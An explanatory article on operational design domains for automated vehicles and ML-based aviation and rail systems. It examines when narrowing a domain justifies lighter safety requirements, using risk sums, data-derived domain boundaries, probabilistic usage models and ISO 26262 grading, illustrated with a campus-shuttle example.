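# Operational design domains for AI systems and when a narrower domain justifies lighter safety requirements

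## Operating domains, usage profiles and safety requirements

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developer of an automated system intends it to work. A self-driving car's domain might be divided motorways in dry weather, and a delivery drone's might be daylight and wind below a stated speed. The developer declares the domain and makes no claim that the system is safe outside it. Engineers first used the concept for road vehicles, and it has since been adopted in aviation, rail and general guidance for autonomous systems.

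A narrower operating domain sometimes justifies lighter safety requirements, because a system that works in fewer conditions may have fewer ways to go wrong. For example, a shuttle that circles one campus at low speed may need less evidence of safety than a taxi that will go anywhere. When this reasoning fails, it is often because people use "the operating domain" to mean several different things, only some of which affect how dangerous the system is.

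### What an operational design domain is

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International, a standards body for vehicle and aerospace engineers, first issued J3016 in January 2014. It defines six levels of driving automation. At level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. At level 4 no one has to be ready as long as the system stays within its domain, and at level 5 the domain has no limits. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, traces the ODD definition in the 2018 edition to an earlier attempt by the US Department of Transportation in 2016.

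J3016 defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, as well as "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". An ODD belongs to a feature rather than a whole vehicle. The joint edition of J3016, ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), gives as examples a level 3 feature that drives in heavy traffic on freeways and a level 4 feature that drives in a geofenced city centre (one with a boundary drawn on a map). A single car could have both features, each with its own ODD.

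Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, complains that J3016 leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined, and offers a mathematical version. He starts from a list of attributes of the surroundings, such as road type, presence of a pedestrian or permitted speed. Each attribute *i* has a set *Dᵢ* of values it can take. The operational domain, meaning everything a vehicle might meet, is the set of all combinations of values:

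OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

An ODD is a subset of this, defined by a finite list of statements. Shakeri's example has three statements: the road is a motorway, there are no pedestrians, and the speed stays below 60 km/h.

One domain is therefore narrower than another if it lies wholly inside it, as happens when a developer adds a statement to the list or tightens an existing one. Many everyday comparisons don't meet this definition. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an industry body developing a format for writing ODDs, contrasts low-speed pods and shuttles with a motorway "chauffeur". The shuttles keep to fixed routes but share them with pedestrians and cyclists. The chauffeur may cover thousands of kilometres, but only on dry, divided, four-lane motorway. Neither domain contains the other, and the shuttle's smaller area does not make its domain easier.

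How finely the developer describes the conditions also matters. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, give the example of a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area. A description that contains only "people" omits differences between adults and children that affect safety. In an office, "walls" is too coarse for a robot whose laser sensor cannot detect translucent ones. Too much detail is also a problem, because the number of combinations soon becomes too large to analyze.

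Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York use the term "operational domain model" for any autonomous system and treat ODD as the motor industry's word for it. According to *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the J3016 definition almost word for word, but replaced the driving automation system with an "AI/ML constituent". In EASA's scheme, the complete system has an operational domain and the machine-learning part inside it has an ODD. For a landing aid that finds the runway with a neural network, the operational domain might list airports and visibility limits, while the network's ODD might also include the range of brightness in the camera image.

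Developers have to derive the network's domain from the system's domain, which is hard. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes this step as less well understood than its counterpart in conventional aircraft development, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA gives no further guidance on how to define either domain.

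### Four things that people confuse

A hypothetical driverless shuttle on a university campus will serve as an example from here on. The developer's document for the shuttle states its ODD, including the roads, top speed and weather it is designed for. This ODD is a specification of the product, and the developer can change it by editing the document.

The target operating domain (TOD) is the set of conditions the shuttle will actually meet on its campus. In ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), a standard for describing ODDs, the ODD expresses a specification of the driving system, while the TOD describes an environment in which various systems may have to operate. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a study of low-speed automated vehicles for the UK Department for Transport, calls the ODD "design intent" and the TOD "deployment reality".

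ISO says in one passage that the TOD is often larger than the ODD, because no written ODD can cover everything that happens on a real road. Within a page, it also says that the ODD of any system working in a TOD is expected to include all of that TOD. The first passage probably describes what usually happens and the second what should happen. Where the TOD does extend beyond the ODD, ISO asks for extra measures to reduce the risk, including a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle leaves its ODD. Leaving the ODD is called a domain exit, whether or not the vehicle detects it.

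Sources also disagree on whether a TOD can be specified. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* treats it as impossible. HORIBA MIRA wants the TOD specified down to the route, and would not let a developer test a vehicle in Greenwich and Coventry and then win approval for a Milton Keynes route on which it has never run. These positions are closer than they seem, because an operator can name the route exactly and still have no complete list of what a vehicle will encounter there.

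Neither domain contains any frequencies. An ODD that includes light rain, for example, does not specify how often it rains. Frequencies come from the operational profile, a term from software reliability engineering for the probability of each kind of condition or demand in actual use. Two campuses can have the same roads and the same possible weather, and so the same TOD, but different profiles because one lies in a river valley and is foggy every autumn morning. Formats for writing ODDs have mostly not addressed frequencies. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* that their format could attach a probability to an event, but they do not explore this.

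The last of the four, the training distribution, applies to systems that learn. It is the mix of examples from which the machine-learning component acquired its behaviour, and it may match none of the other three. The shuttle's ODD can include rain even though nearly all its training images show dry conditions. Or the developer may have deliberately made fog far more common in the training set than on real trips, because fog is difficult. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) makes the general point that system-level ODD boundaries do not always match the boundaries of the data that matter to the learned component. One reason it gives is that engineers often use machine learning where they cannot write a full specification, so the learned component's true domain is the hardest to state. A shuttle can therefore be well inside its declared ODD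 while encountering something unlike anything in its training data.

### Risk, requirements and the safety case

Safety engineers measure risk by how often a harm occurs and how bad it is:

risk = frequency × severity

For a system that operates in varied conditions, it helps to split the frequency again into exposure (how often, or for what share of operating time, a hazardous situation arises) and the chance that the system fails dangerously once the situation has arisen. A shuttle that cannot drive safely in fog poses little risk from fog on a campus that never has any. According to HORIBA MIRA, when a vehicle has failed a test scenario, the remaining risk depends on the severity of the consequences and on the exposure to the conditions that trigger the failure. Car makers who follow ISO 26262 also use exposure as one input to the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), a grade from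 A to D for how strict a requirement must be.

Exposure is derived from the operational profile and depends on the surroundings and the pattern of use. It changes when the operator moves the route or alters the timetable, or when the winter is wet. The chance of failure in a given situation is a property of the system, and a developer can reduce it through better engineering.

A safety requirement is something the developer must show that the system meets. It can be a property, such as stopping before hitting a person who steps off the kerb, or a maximum failure rate, such as a limit on dangerous failures per million trips. Hawkins and colleagues start from requirements on the whole system and break them down, tier by tier, into requirements on sensing, control and actuation, then on individual cameras and laser scanners. At each tier, the developer has to justify that the smaller requirements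 together preserve the intent of the larger one. A requirement on one part can become lighter while the requirement on the whole system stays the same. In one case that Hawkins and colleagues discuss, a bought-in sensor cannot meet the requirement the design places on it. The developer adds other components to make up for the limitation and then relaxes the sensor's requirement, without changing the vehicle's.

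The developer brings all this together in a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. Hawkins and colleagues adopt a definition in which the argument concludes that the system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment", so the domain is part of the claim. Their template for the argument has one branch for operation inside the defined context and another for operation outside it, where the system must also remain sufficiently safe. When a developer narrows the domain, the excluded conditions move from the first branch to the second.

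For the campus shuttle, the developer and operator have these figures:

| Weather | Share of trips | Dangerous failures per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Rain | 9.5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Fog | 0.5% | 1 in 1,000 |

The regulator's target is at most 3 dangerous failures per million trips. The middle column shows the operational profile, with the trip as its unit, and the right-hand column describes the shuttle. For simplicity, the example assumes that the weather stays the same throughout each trip, that all dangerous failures are equally severe, and that the numbers are known exactly. Using a single numerical target is also a simplification. HORIBA MIRA advises against a universal threshold for acceptable risk and would have each developer argue that the risk is acceptable for each deployment, for instance by comparison with a competent and careful human driver.

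### What it means to relax a requirement

Relaxing a safety requirement means replacing it with a weaker one, or asking for less evidence that the system meets it, for stated reasons. A narrower domain can justify three quite different kinds of change.

A developer may drop a requirement because the hazard it addresses is absent. If there are no pedestrians on the road, a requirement to recognise them protects nobody. This argument is strong when the hazard really is absent, but Shakeri's motorway example shows that a weaker claim can easily be substituted for it. In his plain-language version, the system operates where pedestrians are prohibited. In the formal version, the attribute "presence of pedestrian" must be false. Only the formal version would justify leaving out pedestrian detection, because people who break down on motorways get out of their cars despite the ban.

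A developer may instead ask for a higher permitted failure rate because exposure is low. Fog affects 0.5% of the shuttle's trips, so the developer might argue that the regulator should tolerate a higher failure rate in fog than in sunshine. This argument accepts that the hazard is present, but it depends on the 0.5% figure, which holds only for one campus and one pattern of use. If the operator moves the shuttle to the river valley, the figure no longer applies and the argument fails, even though the ODD has not changed.

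The remaining option is to require the same level of safety but less evidence. Skoglund and colleagues begin with what car engineers call the "billion-miles" challenge, the enormous amount of driving needed to demonstrate safety in all conditions. A well-defined ODD reduces the number of scenarios to examine, and they expect it to reduce physical testing substantially. They also describe leaving out increasingly improbable situations once the risk from those omitted is low enough. This second step again depends on how often situations occur, and it needs its own evidence. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer who cannot demonstrate safety within the defined conditions may have to restrict them further until the system meets the same standard of proof.

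In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI in aviation, EASA writes that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and asks for evidence that a system performs safely within its declared operational domain. This rules out lighter requirements on the ground that neural networks are difficult to test. A developer could still argue for a shorter test programme in a smaller domain, because the statement is about AI as a technology, not the size of the domain.

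The three moves are easy to confuse. Suppose the shuttle's developer declares fog to be outside the ODD. The shuttle's exposure to fog stays the same unless the operator keeps the shuttle parked on foggy days, or the shuttle recognises fog and stops safely. But the developer might mistake the declaration for the removal of a hazard and drop every requirement that mentions fog.

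## Defining a domain from usage data

Experts usually write the first version of an operational design domain before the system exists. They take a published list of attributes and specify which values of each the system should handle. Once the system or its human-driven predecessor has run for a while, its logs show which conditions it encountered and how often. A developer can use the logs to correct the specification or build a domain from scratch. An argument that some conditions are rare needs those frequencies, but a domain built from logs may not record them.

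### Lists written by experts

For road vehicles, experts can choose attributes from PAS 1883, a taxonomy from the British Standards Institution. ISO 34503, a standard for describing ODDs, uses this taxonomy and adds a high-level format for writing a domain down. ASAM's concept paper for its own machine-readable format requires the developer to place every attribute in the chosen taxonomy either inside or outside the domain. The domain then covers the whole taxonomy, but the taxonomy itself is never complete, as PAS 1883 acknowledges. The campus shuttle's developer could classify every attribute and still overlook sunlight reflecting off wet paving, because the taxonomy had no attribute for it.

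ASAM also wants analysts to be able to quantify exposure to a condition so that they can weight each test result by how often the scenario occurs. They would still need to get the exposure figures from records or statistics.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* describes a domain by its parameters, the allowed range of each and, "when relevant, distributions of occurrences over particular time intervals". The parameters cover the environment, the aircraft's own state and the health of the system, such as whether it must work with a failed sensor. The paper's worked example is a function used during take-off, at speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. These ranges form a rectangle on a graph, but the paper excludes the corner that represents an aircraft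 standing still at 15,000 feet, because no airport has a runway that high.

The same example shows how operating data can expose mistakes in an expert's list. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, which is outside the specified domain, so the developer would have to exclude them or raise the limit to Mach 0.5. A missing parameter is harder to notice. At Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, the aircraft is within the specified ranges, so a monitor that checks only speed and altitude would not flag a problem. But the model responds as if the aircraft were flying at Mach 0.225, because the specification ignores air temperature.

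Data can also narrow a domain for reasons unrelated to danger. In the example, there are too few records of take-offs below sea level to train a model, so the learned component's domain starts at sea level, and another part of the system has to handle take-offs below it.

### Drawing a boundary around the records

Each record in a log can be treated as a point whose coordinates are the values of attributes such as speed, visibility and temperature. The simplest way to turn these points into a domain is to take the lowest and highest value of each attribute and allow everything in between. The resulting box has the same problem as the take-off rectangle. If the campus shuttle has been recorded at 25 km/h in clear weather but never above 8 km/h in fog, the box still includes 25 km/h in fog, because each value has occurred separately.

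A convex hull is tighter. It is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. It also contains everything on the straight line between any two records, which can include conditions more dangerous than either. For example, if the shuttle has records of a dry road at −8 °C and a wet road at +8 °C, the hull includes a damp road at 0 °C, where there may be ice.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a boundary that follows the records more closely. Their method, described in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, is meant for systems whose operating conditions are too complex for experts to write down.

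The method first sets some of the records aside for later use. It then divides the space covered by the remaining records into cells as small as the recording equipment can resolve, and keeps one record per cell as an anchor point. If the shuttle stands at the same stop in the same weather 10,000 times, those visits produce one anchor point. The software stores the number of visits, but this count does not affect the shape of the domain.

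Around each anchor *i* they place a bump, or kernel, whose height is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The height at a condition *x* is the local affinity:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / vᵢₖ)

Here *k* runs over the attributes and *vᵢₖ* is the squared width of the bump along attribute *k*. The widths depend on how the data are spaced. For *N* anchors, a bump in a well-covered region is up to √(ln N) times as wide as the median gap between neighbouring anchors, which is about 2.6 times for 1,000 anchors. An isolated anchor gets a much narrower bump, so a single odd record extends the domain only slightly.

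The overall affinity combines the bumps:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If a condition has local affinities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 to three anchors and almost none to the others, its overall affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.82. A condition can therefore fall within the domain because it is moderately close to several anchors, even if no single anchor would be enough.

This formula is also the reason to count repeated visits only once. Suppose a condition has an affinity of only 0.05 to one anchor. If that anchor counted 100 times, the overall affinity would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 0.99, and the domain would include conditions that barely resemble the shuttle's most frequent stop. In one of the DLR team's experiments, duplicates reduced the overlap with the duplicate-free domain to 0.685, where 1 is a perfect match, and merging them raised it to 0.936.

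Some records may show conditions that experts have already ruled out, such as a slope the shuttle must never use. The developer sets a low ceiling on affinity for these known outside points, and can set it lower where a failure would have worse consequences. The software finds the outside point that exceeds its ceiling by the most, shrinks the bump that contributes most to that point's affinity, and repeats until every outside point is below its ceiling. Christensen and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends. The procedure guards only against recorded outside points, so a dangerous region with none may remain inside the domain.

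The last step is to choose the threshold, the lowest affinity at which a condition counts as inside the domain. The developer decides what share of ordinary operation the domain may wrongly exclude, for example 10%. The software then sorts the affinities of the records set aside at the beginning and, if there are 999 of them, takes the hundredth lowest as the threshold. The next record has at most a 10% chance of falling below it, provided that it comes from the same process as the held-out records. This method does not limit how many bad conditions the domain wrongly includes.

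### How well the boundary fits

In synthetic tests, the DLR team drew anchors from shapes they had defined, so they knew the true shape in each case. The table gives the overlap between the true shape and each reconstruction from 1,000 anchors, with the affinity threshold fixed at 0.5. Overlap is the area the two shapes share divided by the total area they cover together.

| True domain | Kernel method | Convex hull |
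|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 |
| Two separate discs | 0.855 | 0.488 |
| Banana shape | 0.775 | 0.338 |

The hull does badly on the discs and the banana because it includes the empty space. It does well on the ring only because the hole is small, about a sixteenth of the disc. The kernel method's mistakes on the ring are an average of 0.144 from the true boundary, compared with 0.358 for the hull's.

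The method compares less well with standard statistical methods than with the hull. In the team's tests, kernel density estimation, which also places bumps on data points, was slightly better at ranking test points from inside to outside on all four two-dimensional shapes. Christensen and colleagues claim that their method is reproducible: the same records give the same domain in any order, which makes it easier for an assessor to check.

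More attributes make the problem harder. On a five-dimensional shape with 1,000 anchors, a domain defined with the fixed threshold of 0.5 included 86% of the points that should have been outside. Calibrating the threshold on held-out records corrected most of this error. Across three shapes, including the five-dimensional one, the calibrated domains excluded between 93.6% and 99.8% of outside points, and wrongly excluded close to the intended share of inside points. However, all these shapes are far simpler than a street, and five is a small number of attributes.

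The aviation test used two prototypes related to ACAS X, a next-generation aircraft collision-avoidance system. The vertical prototype advises pilots to climb or descend, and the horizontal one advises them to turn. The team took 622,110 anchors for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one from earlier experiments rather than airline logs. They compared each reconstructed domain with the known one, which is a plain box in both cases.

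Over 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the box, as expected, since the records also came from inside it. The share of the box that the method recovered is more informative. With the threshold set to exclude 10% of ordinary records, the reconstructed domain contained 59% of the test points inside the vertical system's box and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's. Christensen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to large parts of the known domain that contain no recorded states. For the horizontal system, another cause may be that the kernels treat headings of 179° and −179° as far apart, although they differ by only 2°.

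The smaller region is not necessarily a better domain than the box, because the records don't show why the other states are missing. Some may be physically impossible, while others may not have come up in the experiments. A collision-avoidance system has to handle a rare encounter even if nobody has logged one.

In a further test, the team removed from the vertical domain all encounters with at most 300 feet of vertical separation and at most eight seconds until the closest approach. They kept 20,000 anchors from elsewhere and treated the 62,192 records inside the removed region as points known to be outside the domain. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of fresh test points from that region. The kernel method accepted 4.2% without the known outside points and 0.55% with them. This is good evidence that the kernel method can exclude a hole inside a domain. The hole was artificial, though,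 because pilots most need the advice in these encounters.

The method cannot distinguish safe conditions from dangerous ones unless someone supplies points marked as outside the domain. If drivers have regularly taken the shuttle through a flooded underpass, the flooded underpass becomes part of the domain. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as one piece of evidence in a safety case.

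### From which conditions occur to how often

The DLR method estimates which conditions can occur, which statisticians call the support of a distribution, but not how often they occur. Two campuses that differ only in how often they are foggy would ideally get the same domain. The team's definition of equivalent domains likewise compares the outputs that a system produces across each domain and deliberately ignores how often each output occurs.

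Frequencies matter only in setting the threshold. The held-out records used for this keep their repetitions, so the 10% limit refers to 10% of actual operation. The developer can use this limit to bound how often the system will meet conditions outside its domain, but the bound is weak. A limit of one in a million would need at least 999,999 held-out records. The limit is also an average over all conditions. Fog affects 0.5% of the campus shuttle's trips, so a domain could exclude every foggy record and still be well within the 10% limit.

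Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, starts from the frequencies instead. He is interested in testing and introduces the problem with a classifier that sorts photographs of cats and dogs. It recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The supplier has promised a German customer 90% accuracy, and the customer asks two testers to check this.

| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
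|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| German mix | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

One tester would pass the classifier and the other would fail it, although both tested the same software and calculated correctly. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, which gives an accuracy of 3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95% = 90.7%. All three test sets have the same support because each contains only cats and dogs, so defining the domain as "cats and dogs" doesn't determine which accuracy figure is right.

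Wiesbrock's solution is a "probabilistically extended ontology". An ontology is a structured description of the things that can occur, with their properties and relations. Wiesbrock's version divides all possible situations into classes, such as "black dog", and assigns each a probability. If 3/7 of the animals are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, "black dog" has a probability of 1/7.

The classes should be fine enough that the system is about equally likely to fail on any situation within one class. If a classifier fails more often on black dogs than on other dogs, "dog" is too coarse. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can systematically refine a realistic ontology to this point, and recommends making it as fine as practical.

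A driving environment has too many combinations of attribute values for anyone to look up the probability of each, so the modeller builds the probabilities up from simpler pieces. The modeller first specifies the marginal distributions, which describe how often each value of an attribute occurs regardless of the other attributes. Weather services can supply the frequency of heavy rain or fog, and each season takes up a quarter of the year.

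The modeller then states how the attributes depend on one another. Some dependencies are strict rules, such as no snow in warm weather. Suppose it snows 5% of the time and is warm 50% of the time. If the two were independent, it would snow in warm weather 2.5% of the time. The rule moves that 2.5% to cold weather and adjusts the other combinations so that it still snows 5% of the time and is warm 50% of the time.

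Other dependencies are looser. Temperature, for example, tends to rise towards midday and then fall, which the modeller can describe with a curve. An algorithm then searches for joint probabilities that match the separate distributions of temperature and time of day while staying as close to the curve as possible. This is a version of the transport problem, the problem of moving a quantity from one arrangement to another with the least total movement. Because real temperatures scatter around the curve, the modeller can add a noise setting that spreads the probabilities out. The result is a Bayesian network, a chain of conditional probabilities from which a computer can draw random situations.

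These dependencies matter a great deal to an argument from rarity. Two conditions that each affect 1% of trips coincide on 0.01% of trips if they are independent, but on 1%, a hundred times as often, if they always occur together. Wiesbrock gives the example of lightning and storms, which risk models often treat as separate causes of damage although they frequently occur together.

His method makes the modeller state such assumptions but doesn't verify them. In his weather model, fog can occasionally occur while the sun is high, and the noise setting determines how often. He suggests checking such settings against data with correlation tests. But a correlation mostly reflects ordinary days, so a model could pass and still be badly wrong about how often an unusual combination occurs. Anyone relying on that combination being rare would need a separate upper limit on its frequency.

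### A probabilistic model of a railway

Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automatic train operation, where a system must detect obstacles on or near the track. He describes a track as three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. Lines are urban, regional, freight or high-speed, and he gives freight lines a probability of 0.4 and urban lines 0.1. He also makes a line's shape depend on its type, so that high-speed lines tend to have longer sections and gentler curves. He then adds signals, road crossings, a station, woodland, weather, cars and the train itself.

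The computer first samples an abstract situation, such as a regional line with five sections, a station and a fast car. It then picks concrete values from the range each word stands for. For example, "fast" might mean 50 to 150 km/h, and the computer might pick 87 km/h. Testers can render the scene in a simulator and show it to an object detector. Wiesbrock reports that the AI-LOK research project tried this with a rudimentary model.

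The railway model shows that the method can handle an environment with many parts. However, Wiesbrock treats every number of track sections from three to seven as equally likely, and does the same for the choice of signals and the behaviour of the cars. He also leaves out drivers' tendency to slow down as they approach a crossing. These simplifications are reasonable in a demonstration, but nobody could use this version to argue that a fast car at a level crossing is rare, because the answer would come from the placeholder values.

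A railway company could replace them with the share of its own labelled records that falls into each class. The records would have to represent current operation, which logs collected for another purpose may not. The visit counts that the DLR method stores but does not use could be applied in the same way. A developer could take the boundary from the anchor points and the frequencies from the counts, and so get both a domain and an operational profile from one set of logs.

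A tester who has a profile can also reuse old results. Applying the German weights to the results for cats and dogs lowers the first tester's 94% to 90.7%. If the classifier is then used in a country with more dogs, the tester only has to change the weights. Reweighting can't help with a class that the tester never tried, because that class has no results.

Weighting by frequency can hide a high failure rate for one group, as Wiesbrock illustrates with a hypothetical detector of people on the track. The detector must miss no more than one person in 100 million. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the detector roughly meets the requirement even though it misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. Wiesbrock proposes setting the limit for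 each group separately. If one group were rare, failures to detect its members would barely affect the average, so rarity alone cannot justify a higher failure rate for that group.

### Choosing the boundary by risk

A developer who knows how often each condition occurs and how often the system fails in it can choose the domain by risk. The developer calculates how much each condition contributes to the total risk, then excludes the largest contributors until the remaining risk meets the target.

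For the campus shuttle, each kind of weather contributes its share of trips multiplied by the failure rate in that weather. Clear weather contributes 0.9 dangerous failures per million trips, rain 0.95 and fog 5. The total is 6.85, more than twice the regulator's limit of 3. Excluding fog would cancel one trip in 200 and lower the rate to about 1.9 per million remaining trips. Excluding rain instead would cancel nearly one trip in ten and leave the rate at about 6.5.

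Neither the support nor the profile would have led to this choice. Fog occurs on the campus, so a boundary drawn around the records would include it. Fog is also the rarest weather, so a developer looking only at frequencies might have dismissed it, even though it causes almost three quarters of the dangerous failures. Severity could change the choice again. If the shuttle drove slowly in fog and its collisions there caused only bruises, while collisions in rain broke bones, the developer would have to weight the failures by severity before comparing them.

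The calculation assumes that the shuttle stays parked in fog. It also requires a failure rate for each condition, which logs of weather and traffic cannot supply. These rates are estimated from tests, so chance will make some conditions look worse than they are and others better. A developer who excludes the conditions with the worst results and then cites the remaining tests as proof of safety will tend to underestimate the failure rate. New tests in the chosen domain avoid this bias, but test data are hardest to collect for rare conditions.

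## The argument from a narrower domain to a lighter requirement

Parking the campus shuttle in fog brings it under the regulator's limit without any change to the vehicle. To turn a result like this into a lighter requirement, the developer has to defend five premises:

1. The operator or the system can decide in practice whether current conditions lie inside the domain.
2. The hazardous condition is absent inside the domain, or provably rare there.
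3. The system stays inside the domain.
4. The developer knows how often the system fails in each condition inside the domain.
5. Average risk is the right measure of whether the system is acceptable.

If all five are true, the developer can weaken or drop the requirement that deals with the hazardous condition, and the system will still be acceptably safe.

Fog varies in density along a route, so a "no fog" rule leaves it unclear whether the shuttle may set out. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a parking system in which each attribute of the domain takes a concrete value at a given time and place. For the shuttle, this would mean replacing "no fog" with something a sensor can measure, such as visibility above 100 metres. The paper also uses decision trees to redraw boundaries from operating data. A developer who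 redraws the fog boundary needs new figures for the share of trips (0.5%) and the failure rate (1 in 1,000), because the existing ones are based on the old definition.

Proving that a condition is rare requires an upper bound on its probability, and a short log contains too little data to establish one. According to *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (2020), a declared domain can limit what the safety case has to cover, but the case is incomplete until the developer also ensures that the vehicle will not leave the domain.

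Even a very limited system may face too many conditions for anyone to assign a failure rate to each. In *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018) analysed a vehicle whose only function is to shield road workers on the hard shoulder of a motorway. They still found the driving situations too numerous and varied for the usual methods of identifying hazards.

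Measurement cannot settle whether average risk is the right measure. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that a developer can apply a measure of risk to all hazardous events together or to each one separately. A system can pass when the measure is applied one way and fail when it is applied the other way.

### The risk sum

The arithmetic behind the argument is a sum over conditions:

total risk = Σ P(c) × F(c) × S(c)

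Here *c* ranges over the conditions, *P(c)* is the share of trips made in condition *c*, *F(c)* is the chance of a dangerous failure on such a trip, and *S(c)* is the severity of the harm. Each trip must fall under exactly one condition. In the shuttle example, every failure is equally severe, so *S* can be left out and the sum gives 6.85 dangerous failures per million trips, compared with a limit of 3.

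The developer could meet the limit by making the shuttle more reliable in fog. Failures in clear weather and rain account for 1.85 of the 3 permitted per million trips, which leaves 1.15 for fog. Since fog affects 0.5% of trips, the permitted failure rate in fog is 1.15 per million divided by 0.005, or 2.3 in 10,000 trips. The shuttle currently fails on 10 in 10,000 foggy trips, so the developer would have to cut failures in fog by more than three quarters.

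Alternatively, the operator could park the shuttle when there is fog, which lowers the rate to 1.86 per million remaining trips. The developer then no longer has to reach 2.3 in 10,000, or any other figure, in fog.

With the other figures unchanged, the failure rate in rain could also rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 2.2 in 100,000 before the shuttle reached the limit again. So the restriction could justify lighter requirements for both the excluded condition and rain, which remains in the domain.

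But the same margin also protects the public when the shuttle sets out in fog by mistake. At its present failure rate, the shuttle could make up to 23% of the foggy trips it used to make and still meet the limit. Suppose the developer then drops the fog requirements and removes the equipment that met them, and the failure rate in fog rises to 1 in 100. The shuttle could then make only about 2.3% of those trips, or none if the developer has also used up the margin on rain. The system therefore has to stay within its domain more reliably as the developer relaxes more requirements because of the domain's limits.

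### Grades under ISO 26262

Car makers who follow ISO 26262 do not calculate this sum. They grade each hazardous event, meaning a combination of a malfunction and a situation in which it could hurt someone. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, sets out the three scales they use:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
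- Exposure runs from E0 (almost never in the situation) to E4 (very frequently).
- Controllability runs from C0 (people can generally avoid the harm) to C3 (difficult or impossible to avoid).

Engineers add the three ratings. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is 6 or less, or if any rating is zero regardless of the sum, the event gets no ASIL and needs only ordinary quality management.

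A brake fault that leaves the shuttle unable to stop for a pedestrian could be fatal (S3). Nobody on board can intervene (C3), and pedestrians cross in front of the shuttle all day (E4), so the grade is D. If the operator fences the route and encounters become rare enough for E3, the sum falls to 9 and the grade to C, even though the brakes and the harm to anyone the shuttle hits are unchanged.

Exposure matters more once the driver is gone. Schildbach expects controllability to rise to C3 for vehicles at automation level 3 or above, because the person inside may be unable to take control. The exposure class alone then determines the grade for a failure that could kill. The right-hand column gives the incident rates Schildbach lists for parts that a developer wants to accept as proven in use.

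| Exposure class | Sum with S3 and C3 | Grade | Incidents allowed per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | 10 | D | 1 |
| E3 | 9 | C | 10 |
| E2 | 8 | B | 100 |
| E1 | 7 | A | 1,000 |

*Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf* (2025), a German text on the design of automated vehicles, explains that the grade sets limits on random failures and determines how much process and method the developer must apply to avoid systematic errors, such as software bugs. A lower grade relaxes both requirements. For random hardware failures, Schildbach gives targets of 10 per billion hours at grade D and 100 at both C and B, so the permitted rate rises tenfold from D to C but does not change from C to B. Schildbach does not consider any of these rates low enough for the public to accept automated vehicles, but treats them as development targets that real systems beat by a wide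 margin.

Everything in the table depends on choosing the right exposure class. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) describes predicting exposure as one of the harder parts of the procedure. ISO 26262 has an annex with tables of typical situations, and the German car industry's association publishes its own. These tables are convenient, but they cover typical driving, which differs from the operational profile of a campus shuttle. A developer who claims a lower class because the domain is unusual needs figures from that domain.

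Restrictions can also lower the other two scores. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) assesses automated vehicles in a depot under two speed ranges and two rules for pedestrians. Below 10 mph, the vehicles can stop within 10 metres and a collision does little damage, but an impact at 25 mph could be life-threatening. Speed limits therefore mainly reduce severity, and keeping people out of the vehicles' area reduces exposure.

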